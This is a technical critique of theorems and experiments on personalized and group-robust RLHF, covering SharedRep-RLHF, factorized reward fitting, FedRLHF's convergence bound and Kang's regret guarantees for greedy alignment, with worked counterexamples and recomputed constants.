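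*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) addresses another weakness of MaxMin-RLHF. MaxMin-RLHF fits each group's reward separately, so its estimate is poor for a small group, which may be the group the policy is supposed to protect. SharedRep-RLHF assumes that the developer knows each user's group. It models each group's reward as a mixture of $k$ shared features, much like PAL's mixtures of prototypes, and then trains a single policy for the worst-off group, with a penalty for uncertain estimates. Mukherjee and colleagues state that they do not aim to personalize to individual users.

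If group $g$ supplies $M_g$ of $M$ comparisons, a separate fit for that group has error of order $\sqrt{d/M_g}$. Sharing features across groups can reduce this error only if there are fewer features than groups, or if something else restricts the features. With two groups and two shared features, for example, the first feature can be one group's reward and the second the other's. The joint fit is then identical to two separate fits, and the minority gains nothing. The error of order $\sqrt{d/M}$ that Mukherjee and colleagues give for every group under SharedRep-RLHF, which is a tenth of the separate-fit error for a group that supplies 1% of the data, therefore cannot hold in general.

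Their proof that MaxMin-RLHF is suboptimal builds on this error bound. It compares the policies that the two methods would choose for one group. If these differ, MaxMin-RLHF's policy loses more reward than SharedRep-RLHF's by at least

$$\rho_{\min}\,\xi - 2c\,\eta_M,$$

where $\rho_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest prompt, $\xi$ is a minimum reward gap between responses, $\eta_M$ is SharedRep-RLHF's error bound, and $c$ depends on coverage. As $M$ grows, $\eta_M$ vanishes and a constant advantage remains. But this advantage is tiny if there are many prompts. With a million equally likely prompts, $\xi = c = 1$ and $d = 4{,}096$, the expression becomes positive only after more than $10^{16}$ comparisons. There is also a problem with $\xi$, which is a minimum over every reward in the class. The class as defined includes a reward that scores all responses equally, which makes $\xi$ zero.

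The sample complexity result is for the single policy. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-group value, SharedRep-RLHF needs a number of comparisons that grows as $d/\varepsilon^2$, as for a single reward, or as $1/\Delta^4$, whichever is larger. The second requirement comes from having to identify the worst-off group. $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in entropy (a measure of how spread out a distribution is) between that group's ideal policy and any other group's. Halving $\Delta$ multiplies the second requirement by 16.

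The use of entropy depends on a lemma that the worst-off group is always the one whose ideal policy is most spread out. The lemma has simple counterexamples. If one group gives two responses rewards of 1 and 1.1 and another gives them 0 and 0.5, the second group is worse off under every policy. But the first group's ideal policy is more spread out, because that group is closer to indifferent between the responses. The $1/\Delta^4$ term is therefore unproven for rewards in general.

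The experiments simulated a majority and a minority with partly shared tastes. For film reviews, the majority wanted concise text, and the minority wanted mainly positive text that was also concise. For school mathematics problems (the GSM8K dataset), both groups gave correctness a weight of 20%. The majority gave the remaining weight to brevity, and the minority gave it to elaborate step-by-step reasoning. The table shows how often the minority preferred each method's response to that of a MaxMin policy trained on the true rewards, so 50% would mean doing as well as that policy.

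| Minority share | MaxMin-RLHF, reviews | SharedRep-RLHF, reviews | MaxMin-RLHF, mathematics | SharedRep-RLHF, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21.4% | 25.3% | 19.9% | 29.7% |
| 5% | 25.2% | 26.0% | 4.9% | 25.3% |
| 10% | 28.3% | 31.8% | 11.4% | 28.9% |
| 15% | – | – | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| 20% | 24.0% | 31.5% | 31.7% | 22.8% |

The reported gain of up to 20% is a 20-percentage-point difference on mathematics at a 5% minority share. MaxMin-RLHF did better at minority shares of 15% and 20%. MaxMin-RLHF's win rate fell from 19.9% to 4.9% when the minority supplied five times as much data, which suggests that results vary considerably between training runs.

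SharedRep-RLHF used two shared features for reviews and 16 for mathematics, with two groups each. In the linear theory, both numbers are too large for sharing to change the best fit. The gains when the minority group is small may therefore come from how gradient descent trains the shared layer, which the theorems do not cover.

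## Whether training reaches the solution the theorems assume

The statistical guarantees for shared features and for groups assume that training finds the exact best fit. When the features are fixed, the loss for a user's weights is convex, or bowl-shaped, so gradient descent with small enough steps approaches the lowest loss from any starting point. When the learner fits the shared features and the user weights together, the reward depends on their product, and the loss is no longer convex.

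### A product of two unknowns

The smallest example has one user and one shared feature. Let the reward difference between responses A and B be $uv$, where $v$ is how much the learned feature differs between them and $u$ is the user's weight. If the user picks A 70% of the time, the average loss is

$$-0.7\log\sigma(uv) - 0.3\log\big(1-\sigma(uv)\big).$$

The loss reaches its minimum of 0.611 wherever $uv = 0.85$, for example at $(0.92, 0.92)$ and $(-0.92, -0.92)$. The loss is not convex, because it rises to 0.693 at $(0,0)$, halfway between these two points, whereas a convex loss would stay at 0.611 between them. The slope at $(0,0)$ is also zero, because changing $u$ has no effect while $v$ is zero, and vice versa, so gradient descent that starts there stays there.

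Other starting points lead to a best fit, except those with exactly opposite values, such as $(0.01, -0.01)$, which lead back to $(0,0)$. But training can be slow near the origin. From $u = v = 0.01$ with a step size of 0.1, both numbers initially grow by 2% per step, so starting ten times closer to zero adds about 116 steps.

The delay is longer for features that few users value. Suppose some users care about a feature, the rest are indifferent to it, and training starts with small values for all users. While those values remain small, they grow at a rate proportional to the square root of the share of users who care. A feature that 1% of users value therefore takes ten times as many steps to emerge as one that all users value just as strongly. If the developer stops training when the average loss levels off, the model may have learned only the common features.

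With $k$ features, the learner can rotate the features and everyone's weights together without changing any reward, so there are infinitely many best fits. This is harmless in itself, but it is hard to show that training doesn't stop at a worse solution. Sankagiri, Etesami and Grossglauser (2025), in *Recommendations from Sparse Comparison Data*, study this problem for recommender systems, where each user and item has a short vector and the reward is their inner product. They add a penalty that fixes the relative scale of the two sets of vectors, and measure error in a way that ignores rotations. Near the true vectors, the loss then behaves like a convex one, and each step of gradient descent reduces the error by a constant factor, even if each user compares only a few pairs.

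The result requires a starting point near the truth. It also assumes that the learner observes exact choice probabilities, as if a user could report preferring A 73% of the time. A standard matrix decomposition provides a good starting point when users give ratings, but Sankagiri and colleagues say it doesn't work for comparisons. Their simulations suggest that a good starting point may be unnecessary, but they don't prove this.

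A learner can avoid the product by fitting the whole table of user weights directly, with a penalty that favours tables built from few shared features. That problem is convex but much larger. For a thousand users, the table has about four million entries, as many as there would be weights if each user were fitted separately. Eight shared features and their weights take only about 41,000 numbers.

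### Alternating updates

Another approach is to fix the features and fit everyone's weights, then fix the weights and fit the features, and repeat. *Preference Completion* (2015) uses this method to learn rankings of items from many users' comparisons. Each half of the problem is convex, and the learner can fit all users in parallel while the item vectors stay fixed. According to the paper, the overall optimum is still hard to find.

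If the learner solves each half exactly, the loss never rises, so it settles at some value, though not necessarily the lowest, as with EM for groups. In the two-number example, a learner that starts with $v = 1$ finds the best fit in one step by setting $u = 0.85$, but one that starts with $v = 0$ learns nothing because every $u$ gives the same loss. Developers can run the training from several random starting points. If the final losses differ, at least one run has missed the best fit, but equal losses do not prove that any run has found it.

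### Reliability and reward scale

A theorem for alternating updates does exist for a related problem, in which annotators share one reward but differ in how reliably they choose. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, assume that an annotator with characteristics $x$, such as age and education, picks the first of two responses with probability

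$$\sigma\big(s(x)\,\theta^\top z\big), \qquad s(x) = \psi_0(x) + \gamma^\top\psi(x).$$

Here $z$ is the feature difference between the responses, $\theta$ contains the reward weights, and $s(x)$ is the annotator's reliability. The functions $\psi_0$ and $\psi$ are known, and the learner estimates $\theta$ and $\gamma$. The model doesn't personalize the reward, but it shares the mathematical difficulty of models that do, because it multiplies two unknowns.

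Suppose one group of annotators picks A over B 73% of the time and another picks it 88% of the time. The product of reliability and reward difference is then 1 for the first group and 2 for the second. These choices fit a reward difference of 1 with reliabilities of 1 and 2, or a reward difference of 2 with reliabilities of 0.5 and 1. They also fit a reward difference of −1 with reliabilities of −1 and −2, which would mean that B is the better response and both groups tend to pick the worse one.

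Liu and colleagues remove the ambiguity by requiring a $\psi_0$ that is not zero everywhere. If $\psi_0$ is 1 for the first group and 0 for the second, and $\gamma$ is the second group's reliability, the only solution is a reward difference of 1 and $\gamma = 2$. This fixes the scale by convention, provided the characteristics in $\psi$ cannot reproduce $\psi_0$, which a further assumption ensures. The published update formulas omit $\psi_0$, so implementing them literally brings the ambiguity back.

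The model can also misrepresent a difference in taste as unreliability. If the characteristics identify the minority in the 60/40 case, a reward difference of 2, with a reliability of 1 for the majority and −2.5 for the minority, fits everyone's choices perfectly. Under this fit, minority users consistently pick the worse response. Comparisons that vary in several features could reveal this error, provided the groups agree about some features and disagree about others.

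Training alternates one gradient step on $\theta$ with one on $\gamma$. After $T$ rounds with $M$ comparisons in total, the squared error satisfies

$$\|\theta_T - \theta\|^2 + \|\gamma_T - \gamma\|^2 \le \rho^T b^2 + \frac{c\log(1/\delta)}{(1-\rho)M}$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta - 1/M$, for some $\rho$ below 1. The bound separates the error from incomplete training, $\rho^T b^2$, from the error due to limited data. With $\rho = 0.9$, $b = c = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and 10,000 comparisons, the data error is 0.003, and the training error falls below it after 56 rounds. Four times as much data would justify only about 13 more rounds.

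The theorem requires training to start close to the true parameters, take small steps, and use data with enough variation in both the responses and the annotators. It also requires weak coupling, which means an error in $\theta$ barely changes the best $\gamma$, and vice versa. Weak coupling is doubtful when the annotators' characteristics are yes/no categories. If annotators are mostly reliable, raising the coefficient of any category raises average reliability, and a smaller reward scale can largely compensate for this.

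If training runs long enough as the data grow, the estimates have the same limiting normal distribution as an exact fit. Liu and colleagues use this to give a 95% confidence interval for the reward of a response with features $\phi$:

$$\theta_T^\top\phi \pm 1.96\sqrt{\phi^\top S\phi/M}.$$

The matrix $S$ includes the extra uncertainty from estimating reliability. In simulations with five parameters, random starting points, and 200 to 600 comparisons, the parameter intervals contained the true values about 95% of the time. But the intervals were wide, averaging 1.26 even with 600 comparisons, although the true parameters lay between 0.25 and 0.5.

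The intervals were much narrower on PRISM. From 42,306 pairs of responses scored by 1,500 people, Liu and colleagues estimated that being aged 55–64 raised reliability by 0.283 (interval 0.277 to 0.289) and that fluent English raised it by 0.009 (interval 0.004 to 0.014). Both effects are relative to that of the first characteristic in the list, which the model fixes at 1. The intervals are probably too narrow, because the theorem assumes independent comparisons and these were not independent. Each person contributed about 28 pairs on average, some of them built from that person's scores for the same prompt.

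When Liu and colleagues compare answers from two language models, they add the variances of the two scores as if the scores' errors were independent. But both scores use the same estimated weights, so the correct variance depends on the difference between the answers' feature vectors. In one example, the scores were 0.494 and 0.472, and the published interval for their difference ran from −1.14 to 1.18. The correct interval could be far narrower if the answers have similar features.

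They also used the lower ends of the intervals to choose among 20 to 128 candidate answers, as a pessimistic learner would. A separate reward model, used as the judge, scored the pessimistic version higher in 17 of 20 comparisons. Without other penalties, the gain was between 0.7% and 2.2%. The ordinary version's score fell from 294.7 with 40 candidates to 244.3 with 128, and pessimism recovered only 5.5 points of that loss.

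### FedRLHF

Training a policy is a further non-convex problem, even when the reward is simple. Fan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FedRLHF*, give a convergence theorem for a system that trains on users' own devices, so that their feedback never leaves them. Each round has three steps:

1. The server sends the current policy parameters to all $N$ users' devices.
2. Each device generates responses, collects feedback from its user and takes several gradient steps to increase the reward $R_i = R_i^0 + \lambda H_i$. Here $R_i^0$ is an ordinary reward, such as fluency, $H_i$ is the user's feedback and $\lambda$ is its weight.
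3. Each device returns the change in its parameters, and the server adds the average change to the shared policy.

The objective $J$ is the users' average expected reward under a single shared policy. In the 60/40 case, if the feedback equals the users' rewards, the best shared policy gives everyone B. Fan and colleagues suggest that users could keep their own partly fine-tuned copies, but the convergence theorem does not cover these copies.

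The theorem assumes that gradients have length at most $G$ and change at a rate of at most $L$, that their noise has variance at most $\nu^2$, and that feedback is at most $H_{\max}$ in size. The crucial assumption is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition:

$$\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2 \ge 2\mu\big(J(\theta^*) - J(\theta)\big) \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the best set of parameters and $\mu$ is a positive constant. Under this condition, the objective has a slope whenever the policy falls short of the best one, and the slope is steeper when the shortfall is larger. Training then cannot get stuck at a suboptimal point, even if the objective is not concave (the counterpart of convexity when maximizing). In the two-number example, the corresponding condition fails at $(0,0)$, where the slope is zero but the loss is 0.08 above its minimum. The condition holds close to $(0.92,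 0.92)$ with $\mu \approx 0.36$, which is why a good starting point helps.

Theorem 4.1 of Fan and colleagues states that after $T$ rounds

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta^*) - J(\theta_{\text{avg}})\big] \le \underbrace{\frac{L}{\mu T}\big(J(\theta^*) - J(\theta_0)\big)}_{\text{limited training}} + \underbrace{\frac{G^2+\nu^2}{2\mu N}}_{\text{limited users}} + \underbrace{\frac{L}{\mu}\lambda H_{\max}}_{\text{feedback}},$$

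where $\theta_{\text{avg}}$ is the average of the parameters over all rounds. Let $L = 1$, $\mu = 0.1$, $G^2 + \nu^2 = 1$, $\lambda H_{\max} = 0.05$ and the initial shortfall be 1. With 100 users, the bound is 1.55 after ten rounds and 0.65 after a hundred. With unlimited rounds it is 0.55, and with unlimited users as well it is 0.5. The theorem therefore guarantees convergence to a neighbourhood of the best shared policy, and the feedback term sets the size of that neighbourhood.

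Fan and colleagues call the training term's $1/T$ rate linear. In optimization, linear convergence usually means the error shrinks by a constant factor each round, and $1/T$ is slower, or sublinear. Their proof does contain a linear rate. Without the other two terms, each round would multiply the shortfall by $1 - \mu/L$, reducing it to 0.00003 after a hundred rounds in the example. The $1/T$ appears only when they average the shortfall over all rounds. The average shortfall also differs from the shortfall of the averaged parameters. In the two-number example, $(0.92, 0.92)$ and $(-0.92, -0.92)$ are both perfect, but their average is the point where training gets stuck.

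A policy that gives a single response and maximizes only $R_i^0$, ignoring users' feedback, loses at most $2\lambda H_{\max}$ compared with the best policy. If $L/\mu$ is at least 2, the theorem's feedback term is at least that large, so the theorem cannot distinguish between a system that learns from its users and one that ignores them. The floor this term puts on the bound seems to be an artefact of the proof. The objective $J$ already includes the feedback, but the proof subtracts $\lambda H_{\max}$ again in every round as a "worst-case adjustment", which the preceding steps do not require.

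The bound has no term for how much users disagree, although disagreement can cause error. For example, suppose half the users have the objective $-2\theta^2$ and the other half $-\frac12(\theta-1)^2$. The average objective is highest at $\theta = 0.2$. If each device takes many small steps that add up to the theorem's step size, the shared parameter converges to 0.26 instead, even without noise and with any number of users. The proof drops the relevant term as negligible for small steps, but the theorem's steps are too large to justify this. With one step per device per round, the error disappears.

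The PL condition and the bounded-gradient assumption also conflict if the best parameters are unique. The PL condition makes the shortfall grow at least with the square of the distance from those parameters, but with bounded gradients it can grow at most in proportion to that distance. Both assumptions can hold in a limited region around the optimum, but training would then have to start and stay in that region.

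Under Theorem 4.2, bringing the shortfall below $\varepsilon$ requires a total number of samples of order $L(G^2+\nu^2)/(\mu^2\varepsilon^2)$. With the numbers above and the constants from the proof, $\varepsilon = 0.3$ requires 50 users, 100 rounds and 5,000 samples, while $\varepsilon = 0.03$ requires 500 users, 1,000 rounds and 500,000 samples. The proof counts one sample per user per round, however many steps each device takes. The theorem also limits $\lambda H_{\max}$ to 0.01 in the first case and 0.001 in the second, so users can have less influence when the guarantee is more accurate. Fan and colleagues say that each user needs fewer samples when more users join, but the number of rounds in the proof does not fall as users are added.

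The experiments used simulated feedback and only five rounds. In the first experiment, ten users' devices learned to predict whether each user would rate a film at least four stars. Accuracy rose from 62.9% to 77.7%, averaged over five runs. The paper describes the 77.7% as a weighted average of users' accuracies, which is inconsistent with the highest final accuracy it reports for any user, 75.3%. The devices used Q-learning, whereas the theorem assumes policy gradients.

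In the second experiment, five simulated film-review platforms fine-tuned GPT-2 to write positive reviews. Each platform had its own set of about 10,000 reviews and gave sentiment a different weight relative to fluency, from 0.1 to 0.9. Average reward rose from about 0.52 to 0.68 in a single run and overtook that of centralized training after about 1,500 samples. So the method can work when users' goals are compatible. But the paper's claim that the steady improvement matches the $1/T$ rate is weak, because five rounds of improvement would fit many other rates.

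### Is the PL condition plausible for language models?

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the PL condition is strong, but argue that methods such as PPO make it more reasonable by producing smoother updates. However, the condition applies to the objective, and changing the update rule doesn't change the objective.

The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition fails even for a policy with one parameter and two responses. Let A have reward 1 and B reward 0, and let the policy produce A with probability $p = \sigma(\theta)$. The slope is $p(1-p)$ and the shortfall is $1-p$, so the condition requires $\mu \le p^2(1-p)/2$. This bound is about 0.06 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.00005 at $p = 0.01$. It approaches zero as $p$ does, so no positive $\mu$ works for every policy. A policy that rarely produces a user's favourite response gets little information about how to improve. At $p = 0.01$, $L/\mu$ is about 2,000,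 so the guaranteed improvement per round is only 0.05% of the shortfall.

*On Global Convergence Rates for Federated Softmax Policy Gradient under Heterogeneous Environments* (Labbi, Mangold and colleagues, 2025) uses weaker inequalities whose constants depend on the current policy. For one user, these hold when the policy has a separate parameter for every action in every situation. Adding an entropy bonus, which rewards varied actions much as a KL penalty discourages leaving the reference policy, gives a faster rate, but the constant then includes the square of the smallest action probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that square is at most $4 \times 10^{-10}$, and the constant is also divided by the number of possible situations.

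Labbi and colleagues show that even these weaker inequalities can fail for the average objective when users' environments differ. The inequalities still hold if every conversation consists of one prompt and one response, because users then differ only in their rewards and prompts, and the average objective is that of a single user with suitably averaged rewards. In longer conversations, the same response can lead different users to write different replies, so the inequalities may fail for the average objective. The best shared policy may then have to randomize. Labbi and colleagues nevertheless prove convergence up to an error floor that depends on how much the environments differ. For a target error $\varepsilon$ above that floor, the number of rounds grows as $1/\varepsilon$, or as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ with the entropy bonus.

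Without such a condition, theorems usually guarantee only that the gradient becomes small. *FedGuide* (2026), which also trains a policy across several devices, proves this up to approximation errors, and proves linear convergence only when it adds the PL condition. A small gradient does not show that the policy is good, since the gradient is also zero at $(0,0)$ in the two-number example.

### Neural networks

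Gaur, Bedi and colleagues (2024) gave what they believed was the first convergence rate for RLHF with neural networks, for a single shared reward, in *On the Global Convergence of Online RLHF with Neural Parametrization*. Their analysis accounts for how a change in the reward changes the policy, which in turn changes the responses that people compare. The sample complexity is of order $\varepsilon^{-7/2}$, where $\varepsilon$ bounds the *square* of the shortfall, so halving the shortfall takes $2^7 = 128$ times as many samples.

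This result also assumes there are no bad stopping points. Its condition, weak gradient domination, requires the slope to be at least proportional to the shortfall. Near the optimum this is less demanding than the PL condition, but it still rules out a zero slope at any point that isn't optimal. The two-number example, in effect a tiny neural network with one linear hidden unit, violates both conditions at $(0,0)$.

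Some error terms in Gaur and colleagues' bound do not shrink with more samples. One is proportional to $D^7/m^{1/6}$ for a network with $D$ layers of $m$ units. If constants are ignored, a two-layer network would need about $4 \times 10^{18}$ units per layer to bring this term below 0.1.

No comparable theorem appears to exist for neural networks trained on comparisons from people with different rewards. The closest result is in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026), which studies a method for finding starting weights that can be adapted to a new task in a few training steps. The paper proves that training gets close to the best starting weights, and that those weights are close to each task's own solution. But it assumes that rewards are linear in fixed features, and that each task's comparisons vary in every feature direction. These assumptions make the loss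 convex, which avoids the difficulty of learning the features.

*From Correctness to Preference* (2026) trains language-model agents with personalized rewards and explicitly does not aim for a global convergence guarantee. It analyzes a bias in the training signal instead. GRPO, a relative of PPO, judges each response against the average reward of a group of responses. If that group mixes users who tend to give high rewards with users who tend to give low ones, a response can look good or bad because of who received it. The paper's method compares each response with a baseline built from similar users and the user's own history. This can reduce the bias in each update but does not guarantee that the updates lead to the user's best policy.

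## Learning while serving users: regret guarantees

Fitting errors matter more when a system learns from the people it serves, because each fit determines which responses users see and compare next. A bad early fit could keep the learner from collecting the comparisons that would correct it. Kang proves that the learner cannot stay stuck this way forever if it computes the exact best fit after every round and every user clearly prefers one response to all others. Total regret then stays below a fixed number however long the system runs, but that number is enormous. The user diversity that Kang presents as necessary also appears to follow from the other assumptions.

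### The greedy loop

With two responses per comparison, each round of Kang's loop has four steps:

1. A user arrives with a prompt. Both are random.
2. The learner samples two responses from that user's current policy, and the user picks one.
3. The learner refits the shared features and all users' weights to every comparison made so far.
4. The learner sets each user's policy to the reference policy reweighted by $\exp(\hat r_i/\tau)$, where $\hat r_i$ is the fitted reward.

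The loop is greedy because the learner never shows a response just to find out whether the user likes it. The learner still explores because its policy stays random. If all rewards lie between $-B$ and $B$, every response keeps at least $e^{-2B/\tau}$ times its probability under the reference policy. For $B = 3$ and $\tau = 1$, this factor is about 1/403.

Kang calculates regret only for the response that the fitted reward ranks highest, then averages it over users and prompts, so the fitted reward can be quite wrong without causing any regret. For example, if a user's reward for response A is 0.85 higher than for response B and the fitted reward puts the difference at 0.5, A still ranks first.

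A stricter measure compares the whole policy with the best penalized policy. With $\tau = 1$ and a reference policy that gives A and B equal chances, the policy in this example produces A 62% of the time instead of 70%, which lowers the penalized objective by 0.014. This loss is roughly proportional to the squared error of the estimate, which shrinks as $1/t$ after $t$ rounds, so the total loss over $T$ rounds grows as about $\log T$. Wu and colleagues proved the same rate in 2025 for greedy learning from a single reward. Kang (2026) argues in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* that the logarithm comes from refining the policy's probabilities, and that the learner may have identified the best response much earlier.

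That is the relevant measure for a developer who uses the learned reward to pick one answer from several candidates, but it doesn't describe what users receive during the loop. Even with a perfect estimate, the policy in the example produces B 30% of the time, so the user loses an average of 0.25 in reward per response, or about 254 over a thousand responses.

### A gap between the best response and the rest

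Besides realizability, Kang makes two assumptions. The first, C1 (compactness), requires the model's parameters to lie in a closed and bounded set and the rewards to change continuously with them. Linear rewards with bounded weights and features satisfy C1, as do neural networks with bounded weights and continuous activation functions.

C2 requires each user's best response to almost every prompt to beat the second-best by at least a uniform gap $\Delta > 0$. The same $\Delta$ must work for the true rewards and for every model in the class that the learner fits.

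Suppose a user prefers A to B by a small gap $\Delta$ and compares them in every round. The earlier argument from Hoeffding's inequality allows about $8/\Delta^2$ wrong rankings. Each adds $\Delta$ to the regret, for a total of $8/\Delta$, which is 80 for a gap of 0.1 and 800 for a gap of 0.01. This total is finite for each user, but no single bound holds for all users unless their gaps have a positive minimum.

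C2 is much more restrictive than it looks. Under C2, changing every reward by less than $\Delta/2$ cannot change which response is best. So if we can move continuously from one model to another without leaving the class, both models must recommend the same responses. We can do this for any two models in an ordinary class, such as all weights up to a given length, so if such a class satisfied C2, all its models would make the same recommendations and there would be nothing to learn. To satisfy C2 and leave something to learn, a class must consist of separate pieces, with the models that produce near-ties removed.

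Each new prompt further narrows the set of possible weight vectors for a user. Suppose there are two features, the weight vector has length at most 3, $\Delta$ is 0.1, and each prompt has two possible responses whose feature vectors differ by a vector of length 1. Each prompt then rules out at least 2% of the possible directions for the weight vector. If the feature differences point in evenly spread directions, 48 prompts rule out every possible weight vector.

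Kang's single-user simulation, with six responses and 20,000 prompts, shows how rare a uniform gap can be. Kang had to generate 47 random problems to find one with a gap of at least 0.2 on every prompt. Even then, only the true reward satisfied the condition. Kang acknowledges that the fitted class did not, because it contained a model that scores all responses equally.

Kang defends the gap by pointing out that people often disagree about close comparisons, so it is natural to treat responses as equal when they can't perceive the difference in quality. This works for isolated near-duplicates, such as two answers that differ by a comma. But a user who wants short answers may be unable to tell 100 words from 101, or 101 from 102. If the developer merges every such pair, answers of 100 and 300 words end up in the same class.

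### Why regret stays bounded

Theorem 4.4 of Kang states that under C1, C2 and user diversity, total expected regret is bounded for all numbers of rounds and all true rewards in the class. The proof has five steps:

1. **Isolate the mistakes.** Because of the gap and compactness, the models in the class make only finitely many different sets of recommendations. A model's expected regret per round is therefore either zero or at least some $\varepsilon > 0$.
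2. **Find a loss gap.** Any model with positive regret also predicts choices worse than the true model does. On pairs sampled from the reference policy, its expected negative log-likelihood is higher by at least some $g > 0$.
3. **Transfer the gap to the loop.** Each sampled response has at least $e^{-2B/\tau}$ times its reference probability, so each pair has at least $e^{-4B/\tau}$ times its own. On the pairs that users actually compare, the loss gap is at least $\gamma = g\,e^{-4B/\tau}$.
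4. **Bound the chance of a mistake.** After $t$ rounds, the probability that the best fit has positive regret is at most $2\mathcal{N}e^{-ct}$. Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the covering number of the class at resolution $\gamma/32$, and
$$c = \frac{\gamma^2}{128(\log 2 + 2B)^2}.$$
5. **Add up the rounds.** These probabilities shrink exponentially, so their sum is finite. Total regret is at most the largest possible loss in one round times about $(\log(2\mathcal{N}) + 1)/c$.

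The constant $c$ makes the bound useless in practice. With $B = 3$, $\tau = 1$ and $g = 1$, the largest loss gap the proof allows, $\gamma = e^{-12} \approx 0.000006$ and $1/c$ is about $1.5 \times 10^{14}$ rounds. A service that collected a billion comparisons a day would take more than 400 years to collect that many. The factor $\log(2\mathcal{N})$ multiplies the number of rounds by another 17, even if the class has only one weight.

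Nearly all of this comes from the third step, which allows for a policy that makes every informative pair as rare as possible. A heavier penalty limits how rare those pairs can become. At $\tau = 10$, $1/c$ falls to about 63,000, but the policy then stays so close to the reference policy that even a response with the highest possible reward becomes at most 1.8 times as likely.

The bound also worsens with the number of users. If a model is wrong about only one of a thousand equally common users, that user's comparisons make up 0.1% of the data, so the average loss gap is a thousandth of the gap for that user alone. Because $c$ depends on the square of the gap, the guarantee requires a million times as many rounds as it would for that user alone.

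Kang's exponential bound for a fixed log of pairs from the reference policy doesn't require the third step, so $1/c$ in the example is about 5,700 comparisons. The number of comparisons needed to reach a target regret $\varepsilon$ grows as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so each tenfold reduction in regret takes about 13,000 more. With a rate of $1/\varepsilon$, each such reduction would require ten times as much data. Kang also proves that no learner can improve on the logarithmic rate in general.

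Coverage doesn't appear in the offline theorem, but it affects the size of the loss gap. Suppose a model is wrong about only one response, which the reference policy produces once in 10,000 samples. Only about one logged pair in 5,000 contains that response, so the loss gap is 5,000 times smaller than it would be if every pair did, and $1/c$ is 25 million times larger.

The offline guarantee needs much less data than the online one, but this does not mean that developers should avoid learning online. The online proof does not account for the benefit of comparing responses that the learner currently rates as good, although these comparisons often determine which response is best.

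### What the simulations add

In simulations, regret was far below the bounds. In Kang's single-user simulation, with 25 parameters and 200 rounds, regret levelled off after about 100 rounds on average over 50 runs. Offline, with between 100 and 1,000 comparisons, an exponential curve fitted the decline in regret better than a curve proportional to $1/n$ ($R^2$ of 0.88 against 0.66 on a log scale).

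The personalized simulation in Kang was larger, with ten users, ten shared features, and 100 prompts and 100 possible responses per user. Kang ran it once for each of three values of $\tau$, for 400,000 rounds.

| $\tau$ | Regret after 200,000 rounds | Regret after 400,000 rounds | Last round with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37,805 | 37,805 | 102,781 |
| 1 | 40,630 | 40,902 | 379,720 |
| 0.5 | 41,351 | 41,362 | 225,496 |

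Most of the regret came early, as the theorem predicts. But the learner with $\tau = 1$ was still making errors near the end of its run, when it had more than a thousand comparisons for each of its 350 parameters. Its regret rose by 272 in the second half of the run. Regret growing as $392\log T$ plus a constant would rise by the same amount, so the totals are consistent with both bounded regret and unbounded logarithmic growth. Kang calls the runs a qualitative sanity check.

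The simulated loop also differs from the one in the theorem. The learner sampled only one response from its own policy and drew the other uniformly from all candidates, so every response stayed reasonably common in the data. It fitted the features and weights by alternating updates, which may not find the exact best fit. Kang multiplied the users' weights by 100, which raised the smallest gap between best and second-best responses from 0.01 to 1. At that smallest gap, the chance that a user picks the better response rose from 50.2% to 73%.

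### Is user diversity necessary?

Kang's main claim is that regret stays bounded if and only if users are diverse enough. The definition compares two models that assign users nearly the same weights but have different shared features. Let $g(x,y)$ now be the difference between the two models' feature vectors for a response, and let $G$ be the average of $\theta_i\theta_i^\top$ over users, where $\theta_i$ is user $i$'s weight vector. Kang calls the users diverse if

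$$\mathbb{E}\big[g(x,y)^\top G\, g(x,y)\big]$$

stays above a positive number for all such pairs of models whose recommendations differ, even as the difference in their weights shrinks to zero. It is enough that the users' weights spread over all $k$ features, much as in Park and colleagues' condition. Theorem 4.5 states that if diversity fails, every learner whose sampling stays close enough to the reference policy has regret of at least a constant times $\log T$ for some true rewards in the class.

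But diversity seems to follow from C1 and C2. The expression above is the average over users of $(\theta_i^\top g)^2$, the squared change in a user's reward when one model's features replace the other's. If this average is zero, the change of features affects nobody's reward, and therefore nobody's best response.

We can make this precise with Kang's own lemmas:

1. Suppose diversity fails. Then there is a sequence of pairs of models in which the difference in weights and the expression above both approach zero, while the regret from using one model when the other is true stays at or above $\varepsilon$.
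2. Together, these two limits force the average squared difference in rewards to zero, so the two models' expected losses also become equal.
3. Because the class is compact, some of these pairs converge to a limiting pair that is also in the class. Losses change continuously with the models (Lemma E.3), so the limiting pair has equal losses.
4. By Lemma E.5, equal losses imply equal rewards for every user who appears with positive probability, on almost every prompt. The regret between the limiting models is therefore zero.
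5. Regret also changes continuously with the models (Lemma E.3 again), so the regret between the limiting models must be at least $\varepsilon$. This is a contradiction.

Theorem E.14 shows that diversity is equivalent to the loss gap in the second step of the bounded-regret proof. In the appendix on offline learning, Lemma F.1 derives this gap from C1 and C2 alone, and Kang notes that the gap is not an additional diversity assumption. The offline theorem therefore needs no diversity condition, although the abstract says that the offline rate depends on one.

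Kang's single-user theorem has no diversity condition either. It covers many users if we treat the user's identity as part of the prompt. A personalized reward is then an ordinary reward for a longer prompt, so C1 and C2 carry over unchanged.

The proof of the lower bound gives another reason for doubt. It picks two models so similar that no learner can distinguish them within $\log T$ rounds, and counts the learner's mistakes during those rounds as regret. If diversity failed, there would be pairs of models as similar as we like, so we could pick two that no learner can distinguish within $T$ rounds. The same proof would then give regret proportional to $T$, so the bound is logarithmic only because the proof uses a less similar pair than it could.

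Theorem 4.4 is therefore more general than Kang claims, because it holds without the diversity condition. Theorem 4.5 applies to no class of models that satisfies its assumptions. The simulation doesn't test whether the diversity condition is necessary, because its users were diverse. Its diversity score of 17.46 is hard to interpret, since it would have been 0.0017 if Kang had not multiplied the weights by 100.

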